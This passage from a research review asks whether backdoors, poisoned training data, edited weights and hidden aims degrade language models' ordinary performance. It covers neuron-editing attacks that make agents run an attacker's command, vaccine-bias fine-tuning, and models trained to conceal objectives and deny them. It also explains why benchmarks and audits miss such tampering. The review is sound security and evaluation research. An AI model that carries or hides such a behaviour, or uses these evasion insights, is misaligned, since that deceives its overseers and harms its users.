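Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found much larger failures. They put many backdoors into Qwen3-8B and tested it on multi-step tasks in three simulated settings: a bank, an office workspace and personal chores. The original model completed only 50% to 69% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the setting. Huang and colleagues also tested a control fine-tuned only on ordinary examples.

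Models whose weights were all updated generally stayed close to the original's ordinary performance, though some fell to completing only 0% to 4% of ordinary tasks. In six configurations that instead trained a small set of added weights, the backdoor worked every time, but the agent completed only 0% to 8% of ordinary tasks.

The usual backdoor metrics did not reveal these collapses. An agent that can hardly do anything without its trigger also won't carry out the malicious action without it, so its leakage rate can be zero.

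The collapses show that a backdoor can work even when the agent is unusable, so an attacker has to test both the backdoor and ordinary tasks. An attacker who tried a few such tasks before releasing the model would notice the damage and choose different training settings, so the collapses don't show that agent backdoors are usually easy to spot.

Smaller losses would be hard to detect in these tests. The three settings contain 16, 40 and 26 ordinary tasks, so failing one more task in the smallest, the bank, lowers the score by more than six percentage points. A model that scores "near" the original could still have lost enough performance to matter to users.

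### When the model is unchanged

In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) altered agents' plans, the material they retrieved from memory, or the results their tools returned, and left the models' weights unchanged. They also report clean accuracy, but this is the success rate of an untampered agent, so it doesn't show whether a backdoored agent keeps its normal performance. Depending on the underlying model, it ranged from 25% to 82% for writing code, 58% to 88% for answering questions, 40% to 64% for driving decisions and 96% to 99% for web tasks.

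They also measured task success during the attacks, with the trigger present. Neither figure measures how a model with a backdoor in its weights performs on ordinary inputs, because one comes from untampered agents, which have no backdoor, and the other from attacked agents, whose inputs contained the trigger.

Feng and colleagues conclude that attacks often leave task accuracy largely intact, but their results are more mixed. GPT-5 mini answered 77.6% of questions correctly without an attack and between 44.5% and 59.2% under the various attacks. The paper cites Kimi K2 as an example of accuracy rising under attack, from 71.25% to 73.77%. But the results table lists 56.39% for that attack, which would be a fall of almost 15 points.

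### Few studies test whole tasks

Only four of the studies described so far tested models with altered weights on multi-step tasks without the trigger. Two are the studies by Dai and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) used 200 WebShop instructions unrelated to the backdoor's subject, along with five other kinds of agent task. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) used operating-system, database and shopping tasks, and judged the performance loss in backdoored agents "acceptable".

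Li, Liang and colleagues report success rates for cleanly fine-tuned agents, which are a suitable baseline, but some of these rates are very low. Their clean Llama agent completed only 11.9% of the operating-system tasks, so a backdoor could have lowered its score by at most 11.9 points. The clean agents scored between 61% and 69% on WebShop, which leaves much more room to detect damage.

Poisoned training can also appear to help. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which tampering with a tiny share of an agent's recorded training tasks implanted a backdoor while the agent's performance improved. The survey warns that evaluators may take such an improvement as a sign that training succeeded. They may be right, since most of the training data was ordinary. But the 30-point gains in *SilentCall* show that an agent can improve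 because of its ordinary training and still carry a backdoor.

Some studies of agent backdoors test ordinary ability only through conversation. Matsuoka reports that Back-Reveal, a 2026 attack on models that use tools, lowered MT-Bench scores by less than 1%. This suggests the model still writes good answers, but doesn't show whether it still chooses the right tools, recovers from errors or finishes multi-step tasks.

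## Does it hold when the tampering is in pretraining or in the weights?

Most of the studies so far implanted a backdoor through fine-tuning. An attacker can also act earlier, by planting web documents that a developer then collects for pretraining, or afterward, by editing the finished model's weights. The side effects of poisoned pretraining data are hard to measure, because the poison is a tiny part of an enormous training run and few researchers can afford to repeat the run without it. The side effects of editing weights are easier to measure, because the original model is identical except for those edits and so serves as an exact control.

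### A few hundred documents among billions of words

In the largest pretraining experiments of this kind, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the largest. The implanted behavior was to write gibberish after a trigger.

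The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. In the 13B models, those 250 documents accounted for about one in every 620,000 training tokens. So little text is unlikely to make a model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

The experiment barely tests whether poisoning harms normal performance, however. Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of the text that the models wrote with and without the trigger. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and they considered a rise of 50 enough to make the text noticeably worse. They used the untriggered text only as the baseline. If poisoning had made ordinary writing slightly worse, the baseline would have risen and the attack would have looked slightly weaker, with no sign of the damage. Perplexity also can't be used to detect a model that writes fluently but gets its facts wrong.

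Souly and colleagues report no benchmark scores for these models, and all 72 were trained on some poisoned data. The models trained with 100 poisoned documents are the closest to a control, because that amount of poison failed to create a backdoor.

### Eight benchmarks on one poisoned model

The benchmark scores come from a separate experiment with Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. Souly and colleagues resumed training from a copy saved near the end, inserted five batches of poisoned text, and then trained on clean text for the remaining 995 of the original 143,000 batches. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German.

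Souly and colleagues compared this model with the ordinary Pythia-6.9B, which they tested themselves. The ordinary model is close to a matched clean control, because the two models shared all their training up to the last thousand batches. The table also gives the ordinary model's published scores. All scores are percentages, and the last column gives the difference, in percentage points, between Souly and colleagues' own scores for the two models.

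| Benchmark | Clean model, published | Clean model, retested | Backdoored model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 33.1 | 32.9 | 32.6 | −0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.6 | 68.5 | 68.7 | +0.2 |
| LAMBADA | 68.9 | 68.8 | 69.1 | +0.3 |
| LogiQA | 21.5 | 23.0 | 22.0 | −1.0 |
| PIQA | 76.0 | 75.8 | 75.6 | −0.2 |
| SciQ | 99.1 (probably a misprint) | 91.1 | 91.7 | +0.6 |
| WinoGrande | 63.1 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 0.0 |
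| HellaSwag | Not given | 49.6 | 49.7 | +0.1 |

Four scores rose, three fell and one stayed the same, with an average change of −0.04 points. The largest change was a one-point fall on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. The clean model scored 1.5 points higher on LogiQA in the retest than in the published test, a larger difference than the one between the clean and backdoored models. Compared with the published score alone, the backdoored model would have appeared half a point better than the original.

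LogiQA could hardly have revealed damage anyway, because random guessing on its four-choice questions scores about 25% and neither model did better than that. The scores on SciQ, PIQA, LAMBADA and ARC-Easy are more informative because they could have dropped much further.

The paper lists the published SciQ score as 0.991 and the retested score as 0.911, but gives the difference between them as 0, so the published figure was probably meant to be 0.911. This doesn't affect the comparison with the backdoored model, which uses the retested score.

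These results come from a single backdoored model, tested after 995 batches of clean training that may have repaired some earlier damage.

Poisoning didn't change clean accuracy, which here means staying in English when the trigger is absent. Near-trigger accuracy dipped, meaning the model sometimes switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger, but it quickly returned to almost 100% as clean pretraining continued. In other Pythia runs, which mixed poisoned text with ordinary text, near-trigger accuracy didn't drop.

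Souly and colleagues point out that this recovery helps an attacker whose poison enters early in training, because it makes the backdoor harder to detect. But the same clean training also slowly weakened the backdoor. When they then put the model through a simulated alignment stage, which taught it to answer German questions in English, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. Developers nearly always train a model further before releasing it as an assistant, so it is more useful to test a backdoor that survives this later training.

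### A backdoor that survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, took poisoned models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters through a complete training process. They trained the models on about 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each one into an agent that writes terminal commands. The backdoor made the agent write a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

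In the main experiments, 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, about 600 times the share used for the 13B models with 250 poisoned documents. Later training used only clean data and consisted of fine-tuning on examples, direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks that a program can check.

Hu and colleagues also put one unpoisoned model of each size through the same stages as a matched clean control, which the from-scratch experiments by Souly and colleagues lacked. After pretraining, they averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks of common sense and school science. The poisoned models' average was within one point of the control's at every size. At 4B, the poisoned average was 58.5% and the control's was 58.3%.

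After each later stage, they asked the models to turn 300 plain-English requests into terminal commands. The table gives the results for the 4B models at the end of training. Of the poisoned models, it includes only those that were trained on the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

| Measure | Unpoisoned 4B model | Poisoned 4B models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the command correct | 64.6% | 67.2% | +2.6 |
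| Whole command matches the reference | 11.9% | 11.5% | −0.4 |

With 300 requests, the standard error of the control's score is nearly three points on the first measure and nearly two on the second, so chance could explain both differences. Hu and colleagues report the same pattern for the smaller models and after the earlier stages. They conclude that a capability test on clean inputs does not reveal the backdoor, which is reasonable given the tests they ran.

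Those tests were fairly narrow. Getting the first token right is easy, since it may only require choosing the right program. Requiring a match with the whole reference command marks other commands that do the same job as wrong, and a score of 12% has little room to fall. Each request also called for a single command, so the tests probably wouldn't detect damage like the backdoored Llama model's fall on WebShop.

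The strength of the backdoors also varied widely within these averages. Hu and colleagues used two triggers, a rare string and ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. With the ordinary text and the more effective documents, the finished 4B models wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts. The rates for the other three combinations of trigger and document were 10.5%, 3.2% and 0.0%.

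Hu and colleagues trained three models for each combination, so the benchmark average for the 4B models covers 12 models. The backdoor worked reliably in only three of them. If those three had each lost four points and the others none, the average would have fallen by one point. Such a loss seems unlikely, since they describe the poisoned models as tracking the control on every benchmark, but separate scores for the models with the strongest backdoors would be better evidence.

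The poisoned models almost never wrote the malicious command without the trigger. After the later training stages, they wrote it in 0.0% of their answers to the 300 ordinary requests. When Hu and colleagues removed the trigger from their attack prompts or replaced it with a harmless identifier, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. The unpoisoned models never wrote it, even with the trigger present.

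A rate of 0.06% would not affect an accuracy score, but it could still matter when a single mistake runs an attacker's program. At that rate, an agent that handled 1,000 such requests a day would write the command about four times a week. The 0.06% figure is the highest rate Hu and colleagues found, and the risk was evidently much lower on most ordinary requests.

### Changing fewer than ten neurons

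An attacker who can alter a finished model's file doesn't need to poison its training data. In 2023 Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to state one chosen falsehood and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method for putting this kind of backdoor in agents.

They edited three open models: Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT. In the main Nemotron experiment, they changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons (simple computing units) in the last feed-forward layer. They changed six neurons in Qwen. In tests on recorded agent sessions, the edited Nemotron produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of sessions with the trigger and in none without it.

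The structure of the layer explains how such a change can leave other outputs almost untouched. A feed-forward layer adds up the contributions of its neurons:

layer output = Σ aₙ(h) wₙ

Here h is the model's internal representation of the text so far, and aₙ(h) is the activation of neuron n on that text. The neuron contributes wₙ, a fixed set of numbers, multiplied by its activation. A small activation contributes little if those numbers are modest, but it can shift the model's predictions if they are large. Zeng, Severi and colleagues chose dormant neurons, meaning that silencing them barely changed the model's predictions on ordinary text.

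Replacing a neuron has little effect on ordinary text if the old neuron contributed little to the model's output and the new one contributes little unless the trigger is present. Editing a neuron that is active on most text could change nearly every output. The number of altered weights therefore matters less than what those weights did before the edit and when they affect the output after it.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues prove a limit on the side effects of an idealized version of their edit:

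average change in next-token probabilities ≤ √(κ/2) + ε

The change on the left is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of possible next tokens. On the right, κ is the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another) caused by silencing the chosen neurons. The other term, ε, is an upper bound on the effect of the new neurons on ordinary text, and in theory an attacker can make it arbitrarily small.

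In Nemotron and Qwen, κ stayed below 0.001 even when the researchers silenced 128 neurons. If ε is negligible, the average change is therefore at most √0.0005, or about 2.2 percentage points. Choosing the neurons by a cruder method disturbed the predictions substantially more, so the result depends on finding neurons that are actually dormant.

The limit applies only to the ordinary texts the attacker has taken into account. It also assumes that a single neuron can separate the model's representation of triggered text from its representations of all those texts. A neuron that looks dormant on English conversation and terminal sessions might be useful for a rare language or an unusual file format. The guarantee would not cover damage to those uses, and a standard benchmark would probably not detect it either.

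The position of the edit also helps, because these neurons are in the last feed-forward layer and no later layer can amplify a small disturbance. The disturbance can still spread through the text the model writes, since each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A slight change in probabilities that doesn't change a multiple-choice answer could therefore alter the course of a long agent task.

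Zeng, Severi and colleagues cite other attacks that rely on the same general idea. Some restrict an edit to directions that have little influence on clean inputs. Another uses rarely active parts of a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the network processes each token.

### What the edits did to ordinary performance

The actual edits did change the models' predictions on ordinary text. The average KL divergence between the original and edited models was 0.0024 to 0.0026 for Qwen, and 0.0022 or 0.0180 for Nemotron, depending on how many examples the researchers used to fit the edit. By the same square-root rule, the average shift in next-token probabilities was at most 9.5 percentage points for the Nemotron edit with the higher divergence, and at most 3.3 to 3.6 points for the others. The real shifts may have been much smaller.

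The more reliable backdoors didn't disturb ordinary predictions more. Of the two Nemotron edits, the one with the smaller divergence had the higher attack success rate (99.7% versus 98.8%). The two Qwen edits had almost the same divergence, but one succeeded 51.0% of the time and the other 83.7%.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues describe the edited Qwen model as close to the original on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal-based agent tasks. There is some doubt about the Terminal-Bench claim. *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports from the paper that the Terminal-Bench pass rate went from 46.59% to 42.05% in two edited versions of Qwen, and that both kept most of their AIME scores.

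That is a loss of 4.5 percentage points, or about a tenth of the original score. The percentages match 41 and 37 successes on 88 tasks. If there were 88 tasks, the difference is only four tasks, the standard error of a single score is about five points, and chance could easily explain the fall. The two edited versions don't independently confirm the loss, because both are compared with the same score for the original model, which may have been high by chance.

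A test of this size also can't rule out a real loss of several points. Microsoft's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, says the altered agent "passes all evaluations", which is a stronger claim than the Terminal-Bench result supports. Repeating the test many times on both models would show whether the loss is real. Since the models differ only in the edited neurons, any difference that persisted would have to come from the edit.

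The leakage result also depends on the test. In the recorded sessions that gave zero leakage, the model predicted each next token of existing text, so its own small deviations could not build up. Nemotron also wrote freely in a separate test. The Hacker News reports that in one set-up of that test, the attacker's command appeared in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger.

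## Does it hold for biases, false beliefs and hidden aims that have no trigger?

Researchers measure a backdoored model's clean performance on inputs without the trigger. They can't separate out clean inputs this way when a bias, false belief or hidden aim has no trigger. If someone trains a model to discourage vaccination, any parent who asks about a child's vaccines may see the effect, and so may a tester whose benchmark includes a question on measles.

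Normal performance should therefore be harder to preserve. With no rare phrase to confine it, the new behavior may spread into answers on neighboring subjects. It can also lower a benchmark score directly, even when every other ability is intact, because some of the questions may be about the affected subject:

overall score = f × score on affected questions + (1 − f) × score on all other questions

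Here f is the share of the test's questions that the disposition affects. A backdoor with a rare trigger has an f of practically zero on any ordinary test. A false belief about one drug has a tiny f, and a habit of flattering the user could have a large one on a test of conversation.

### Vaccine misinformation in pretraining data

Alber and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* on models trained with medical misinformation. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens in The Pile, a widely used training collection, with false claims about vaccines. These claims made up 0.001% of the data and were spread over about 2,000 articles. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

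Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) recount in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that the poisoning did not change scores on standard benchmarks. NYU Langone, the medical center where some of the researchers work, also reports that benchmarks failed to detect the poisoning.

The poisoned text was a tiny share of the training data, though about six times the share that 250 documents made up for the 13-billion-parameter models of Souly and colleagues. It is unsurprising that so little text left the model's general ability intact. The more notable result is that it changed what the model wrote about medicine without any trigger.

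The change was also modest. Futurism's wording doesn't make clear whether the 4.8% is relative or absolute. If 20% of completions had been harmful before, the new rate would be about 21% if the increase is relative and 25% if it is absolute. Either way, the net change is at most about one completion in twenty, which a test with only a few dozen questions about vaccines could miss.

### Planting false facts by editing weights

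An attacker can also write a false belief directly into a finished model. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, did this with 1,025 false biomedical statements by altering one set of weights in a single layer, about 1.1% of the model's total. The edits made the false completions much more likely and the correct ones less likely, even when the researchers reworded the prompts.

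They conclude that the edits leave performance on other biomedical tasks intact. The main evidence they describe is that perplexity did not change. Perplexity averages over every token in a text, so it is a poor way to detect a few wrong facts. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10 on a test text, and an edit cuts the probability of one token in every 10,000 from 50% to 0.5%. The model now gets that fact badly wrong, but its perplexity rises only to about 10.005.

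Unchanged perplexity is evidence against general damage, since a model that had become worse at writing English would predict ordinary text less well. It is much weaker evidence that the model can still choose between two treatments. Han and colleagues also measured "locality", or whether answers outside the scope of the edit stay the same. Their method did better on this measure than ordinary fine-tuning on the same false statements, so the side effects depend on how the attacker plants the belief.

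They also appear to have planted the facts one at a time, because they report averages before and after each attack. If so, the perplexity result describes models with one false belief each, and doesn't show that a single model could hold 1,025 of them without its perplexity rising.

The false beliefs that Han and colleagues edited into models also affected what the models wrote about related topics. After GPT-J was edited to say that nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, treats high blood sugar, the model repeated the error in answers to several different questions about the drug. A model edited to associate aspirin with treating cancer wrote more about genes, cells and chemotherapy. Across all 1,025 statements, what the models wrote about related aspects of a fact became more similar in meaning to the false statement. This shift is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but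 the p-value doesn't indicate how large it was.

This spread makes the attack more harmful, because it can mislead a doctor who never asks the exact question the attacker had in mind. It also gives a tester more chances to notice something wrong.

The same method also weakened the refusals of a Llama-3 chat model, raising the success rate of attempts to extract harmful content from 2% to 58%. A model edited this way has lost an important part of its normal behavior, even if it predicts ordinary text as well as before.

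### Biased medical advice, with a clean control

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison for biases without a trigger in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to give one of three kinds of bad advice about patients: to avoid vaccination, to take drugs that are dangerous together, or to have unnecessary scans. As a matched control for each bias, they also fine-tuned a model on clean answers for the same task.

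On patient notes, the clean model recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases and the poisoned one in 20.4%. Poisoning also raised recommendations of dangerous drug combinations from 0.5% to 60.2%, and of MRI scans from 45.5% to 97.0%.

Yang and colleagues then tested both sets of models on three public medical question-answering benchmarks. Each table cell shows the clean model's accuracy, the poisoned model's accuracy and the difference in percentage points.

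| Implanted bias | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against vaccination | 81.9% → 78.9% (−3.1) | 73.6% → 69.9% (−3.7) | 64.3% → 62.3% (−2.0) |
| For dangerous drug combinations | 80.8% → 80.2% (−0.6) | 73.1% → 71.7% (−1.3) | 67.7% → 61.2% (−6.5) |
| For unnecessary tests | 80.2% → 81.5% (+1.3) | 72.4% → 72.7% (+0.3) | 61.6% → 64.3% (+2.7) |

They call the differences negligible, which is fair for most of the table, but the choice of questions can't easily explain two of the drops. Based on the standard errors they report, the 3.7-point drop on MedMCQA is nearly four standard errors of the difference, and the 6.5-point drop on PubMedQA is about three.

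Those standard errors don't include variation between training runs, but the three clean models give a rough idea of how large that variation might be. Their PubMedQA scores differ by as much as 6.1 points, so a 6.5-point fall there could be mostly noise. On MedMCQA the clean models differ by only 1.2 points, which makes the vaccine model's 3.7-point fall harder to dismiss as noise. That model also scored lower than its control on all three tests.

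The vaccine bias might have lowered the MedMCQA score by making the model answer vaccine questions wrongly. But this could explain the whole drop only if vaccine questions made up at least 3.7% of the test. If they made up less, the training must have affected other medical answers too. A list of the questions that the two models answered differently would help show which explanation is right.

The poisoned models in this comparison were trained only on poisoned examples, so the table shows the effects of very heavy poisoning. Even so, exam scores fell by an average of only 1.4 points across the nine comparisons, while the rates of the targeted advice changed by between 17 and 79 points. A model can evidently have an always-on bias and still get nearly normal exam scores, though the vaccine model gives some reason to doubt that this is always true.

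### Models with concealed aims

Some researchers have trained models to pursue a hidden aim. This is harder than planting a wrong fact, because an aim can affect many kinds of answer and the model also has to learn to deny it.

Marks and colleagues (2025) built one such model for an auditing exercise, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes. The model learned to exploit known flaws in the reward models used in preference training, and was then trained not to reveal this objective. Several teams tried to work out what was wrong with it, and the one without access to the training data failed. This account includes no capability scores for the altered model or an unaltered one. The exercise tested whether people could find the objective, so a failed audit is not evidence that the model kept its ordinary abilities.

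In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) produced 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, self-promotion, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. "Hidden" here means that the model seldom admits to the behavior when asked. A user could still notice flattery and self-promotion in ordinary conversation.

They tested ordinary ability in three of the 56 models, using four benchmarks of instruction following, one of which requires output in a prescribed data format. On average, the models retained 95.4% of the original's performance, which would be a drop of nearly four points if the original had scored 80%.

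This loss is larger than most of those in earlier sections. But there was no matched clean control, and all three models had gone through the same two stages of training, one to implant the behavior and one to discourage confessions. Ordinary training of the same length might have caused as large a loss. The benchmarks also measure little knowledge or reasoning, and the three models all come from one of the four training methods, so they can't represent the other 53 models.

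Sheshadri and colleagues also compared the altered models' responses and internal activity with the original's. The altered models sometimes invented facts they could not know, such as their parameter count, wandered off topic, or inserted inappropriate content into unrelated answers. Sheshadri and colleagues consider this normal for narrow fine-tuning. It would still make the answers worse for users, and a benchmark of instruction following might not measure that decline.

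Many of the project's first models finished a reply and then invented the user's next message. This was the project's most conspicuous fault, and it appeared in 20.3% of 11,060 audit transcripts. It was unrelated to the hidden behaviors and came from a mistake in the training data, where some examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst case fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases proved to be false alarms. An observer who hadn't traced the fault to its source could easily have mistaken it for a side effect of the implanted behavior, although a clean control trained on the same faulty examples would have shown it too.

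Work from 2026 treats secret loyalties as a separate kind of threat. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that these loyalties can range from responding to a narrow trigger to continuously assessing the context. A broader loyalty could affect more of the model's ordinary answers.

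Researchers have so far built models with relatively narrow loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to favor one politician in specific circumstances and otherwise act as normal assistants. Because this behavior is conditional, the study can't establish whether a broad loyalty would preserve performance.

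Lamerton and Roger's evidence of normal behavior is the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary conversations, without benchmark scores. The divergence stayed below 0.006 in the main models and reached 0.024 in models trained with a smaller share of poisoned data. By the square-root rule used for edited weights, the average shift in next-token probabilities was at most about 5.5 percentage points in the main models and 11 in the others. But the training also penalized this divergence, so the low values are partly a result of that penalty, and an independent test of knowledge or reasoning would be more convincing.

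None of these studies tests the capabilities of a model with a broad, continuous loyalty. The closest evidence is the check on three *AuditBench* models, which suggests a small loss of capability, though the cause is uncertain.

### A benchmark can only measure what it asks about

An invented example makes the unchanged scores in the vaccine study easier to interpret. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, three of them about vaccines, and a clean model answers 800 correctly, including those three. Someone then tampers with the model so that it gets those three wrong but answers the rest as before. In the formula above, f is 0.003, and the score on affected questions falls from 100% to zero. The overall score falls from 80.0% to 79.7%.

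That is a loss of 0.3 points, well within the standard error of about 1.3 points for a score at this level on 1,000 questions. The total would therefore not raise suspicion, even though the model gets every vaccine question on the test wrong. The tampering would have to spoil about 25 answers to lower the score by two standard errors.

The benchmark might also contain no questions about the affected subject. If one question in a thousand is about that subject, a random set of 1,000 questions will include none of them about 37% of the time, and a set of 100 will include none about 90% of the time. In those cases, the false belief can't change the score, however strong it is.

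Han and colleagues tested a case where the questions do cover the subject. They wrote a false statement to match each question in a set from the United States medical licensing exam, and planted these statements in Llama-3 8B. The altered model answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the original. The score may have fallen by less than 36 points, because some of the original answers may already have been wrong, but a change this large would be hard to overlook.

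Adding more test questions doesn't always solve the problem, because some biases concern matters with no correct answer. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes an attempt to make models prefer one company's products to a competitor's, such as Citroën's cars to Renault's. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model gave a higher probability to the response that favored the chosen brand. Neither preference would count as wrong on a test of factual knowledge. Such a test can also miss flattery, because a flattering reply can be accurate.

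Measures other than benchmarks can also miss a behavior if they don't cover the situations where it appears. Lamerton and Roger trained one 7B model without the examples that taught the others when to withhold the loyal behavior. On conversations that resembled the intended circumstances but lacked the essential condition, this model wrongly showed the behavior 22% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the 7B model trained with those examples. On everyday conversations, the two models diverged from the original model by almost the same amount, 0.0052 and 0.0043 respectively. Everyday conversations seldom touch on political extremism, so they gave almost no indication that the behavior had spread.

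## Why does an implanted behavior usually cost so little?

In most of the matched comparisons so far, poisoning changed ordinary scores by a few points at most, and often by less than the measurement error. Much of the explanation lies in how training works. Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the answers in its training examples. If a share p of the examples is poisoned, the average loss is

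L = (1 − p) L_clean + p L_triggered

Here L_clean is the average loss on the ordinary examples and L_triggered is the average loss on the poisoned ones. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) likewise divides the attacker's problem into keeping the loss on clean samples low and making the attack succeed on triggered ones.

A clean specialist is a model with the lowest clean loss that this kind of model can reach, and a poison specialist is one with the lowest triggered loss. A combined model could check for the trigger, then answer like the poison specialist if it is present and like the clean specialist if it isn't. Because ordinary examples don't contain the trigger, the combined model would match the clean specialist on all of them and the poison specialist on all the poisoned examples. Both losses would then be as low as they can go, so giving up any clean performance would only raise the total loss.

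This requires the model to tell the two kinds of input apart and to have enough spare capacity for both sets of answers. If it falls short on either, a low poisoning rate still limits the damage. Moving away from the clean specialist lowers the total loss only if

(1 − p) × rise in L_clean < p × fall in L_triggered

When 1% of training examples are poisoned, a change to the model lowers the average training loss only if the loss on clean examples rises by less than one ninety-ninth of the fall in loss on triggered examples. At 50%, the rise only has to be smaller than the fall. Experiments with little poison were therefore likely to find only small drops in performance on the clean examples' task.

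The results in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) fit this argument. Its trigger is input length, which is a harder test than a rare word because every input has a length. Gemma-3-4B's clean accuracy was 91.01% with the backdoor and 91.68% without it, and clean accuracy stayed stable as the poisoning rate changed.

The argument has two gaps. First, it describes the model with the lowest possible loss, which real training may not reach. Second, L_clean covers only the ordinary examples in the training mix, so a model fine-tuned on email tasks could get worse at algebra without any rise in L_clean.

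### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, make the idea of spare capacity precise for classifiers that choose between two labels. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a classifier can label in any way while still labeling ordinary data correctly with probability 1.

In a simple case, a classifier has to divide points on a tabletop with a flat boundary, and the trigger lifts a point above the table. Every ordinary point has a height of zero, so the classifier can give height any weight without changing how it labels those points. More generally, if the data occupy s dimensions of a d-dimensional space, a classifier of this kind has a memorization capacity of at least d − s.

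Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity for inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce is at least one, and that no attack can meet their definition of success if that capacity is zero. In one of their examples, ordinary data fill the whole space, so any shift in the decision boundary changes the answers on some ordinary inputs.

The number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on the complexity of the classifiers and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that a nearly constant number of documents suffices to poison language models.

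The proofs assume that a perfect classifier exists and that training finds a classifier with no errors on the training data. But a language model never reaches zero loss, because text has many acceptable continuations. Under the proofs' definition, a backdoor succeeds only if some classifier fits all the clean and poisoned examples perfectly, so zero capacity doesn't rule out a backdoor that slightly lowers accuracy.

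The comparison with language models is still plausible when the trigger is a rare string. Large models have many weights, and the text people write is a tiny part of all possible text, which leaves plenty of room to change a model's behavior on other text without changing it on ordinary text. The comparison is weaker when the trigger is something like a date or a subject, because ordinary text contains those too. The theory also doesn't establish how a model will respond to a phrase that only resembles the trigger, because two classifiers can agree on all ordinary data and still respond differently to that phrase.

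### How overlap sets the cost

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study what happens when triggered and ordinary inputs overlap. In their setting, the attacker shifts a share p of the inputs by a fixed amount and relabels them. With a loss equal to the gap between two probabilities, their upper limits simplify to

clean error ≤ (E + C × V) ÷ (1 − p)

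triggered error ≤ (E + C × V) ÷ p

Error here means the average gap between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones. E is the model's error on the entire poisoned mixture, and it usually shrinks as the training set grows. V, the measure of overlap, is the chance that an ordinary input lies far from the center of its class in the trigger's direction. C is a constant.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the first formula divides by 0.99 and the second by 0.01. The same overlap therefore allows about 99 times as much error on triggered inputs as on clean ones, so a poorly separated trigger at a low poisoning rate is more likely to make the attack fail than to damage the model. Wang and colleagues also prove that if ordinary inputs occur where the trigger moves the poisoned ones, some clean error remains however large the training set is.

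One experiment tested the effect of separation on small images by making the trigger patch brighter, and so more distinct. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of objects and animals, this raised the attack's accuracy from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy from 90% to 93%.

Wang and colleagues assume in their theorems that ordinary data become sparser away from the center of each class. They also count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's errors shrink at the same rate as a clean model's as the amount of data grows. The rates can match even when the errors differ by a constant factor, so a poisoned model with twice the clean model's error could still qualify. They extend one result to generative models, but they test it on a generator of handwritten digits rather than on text.

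The theorems also assume that the poisoned share stays fixed as the training set grows. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when that share shrinks toward zero. This unresolved case includes pretraining attacks, because their poison can be a tiny share of the data.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a much simpler model in which the share can shrink. It has a single artificial neuron that separates two bell-shaped clusters of data. They show that

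clean accuracy = best possible accuracy + a term of order p²

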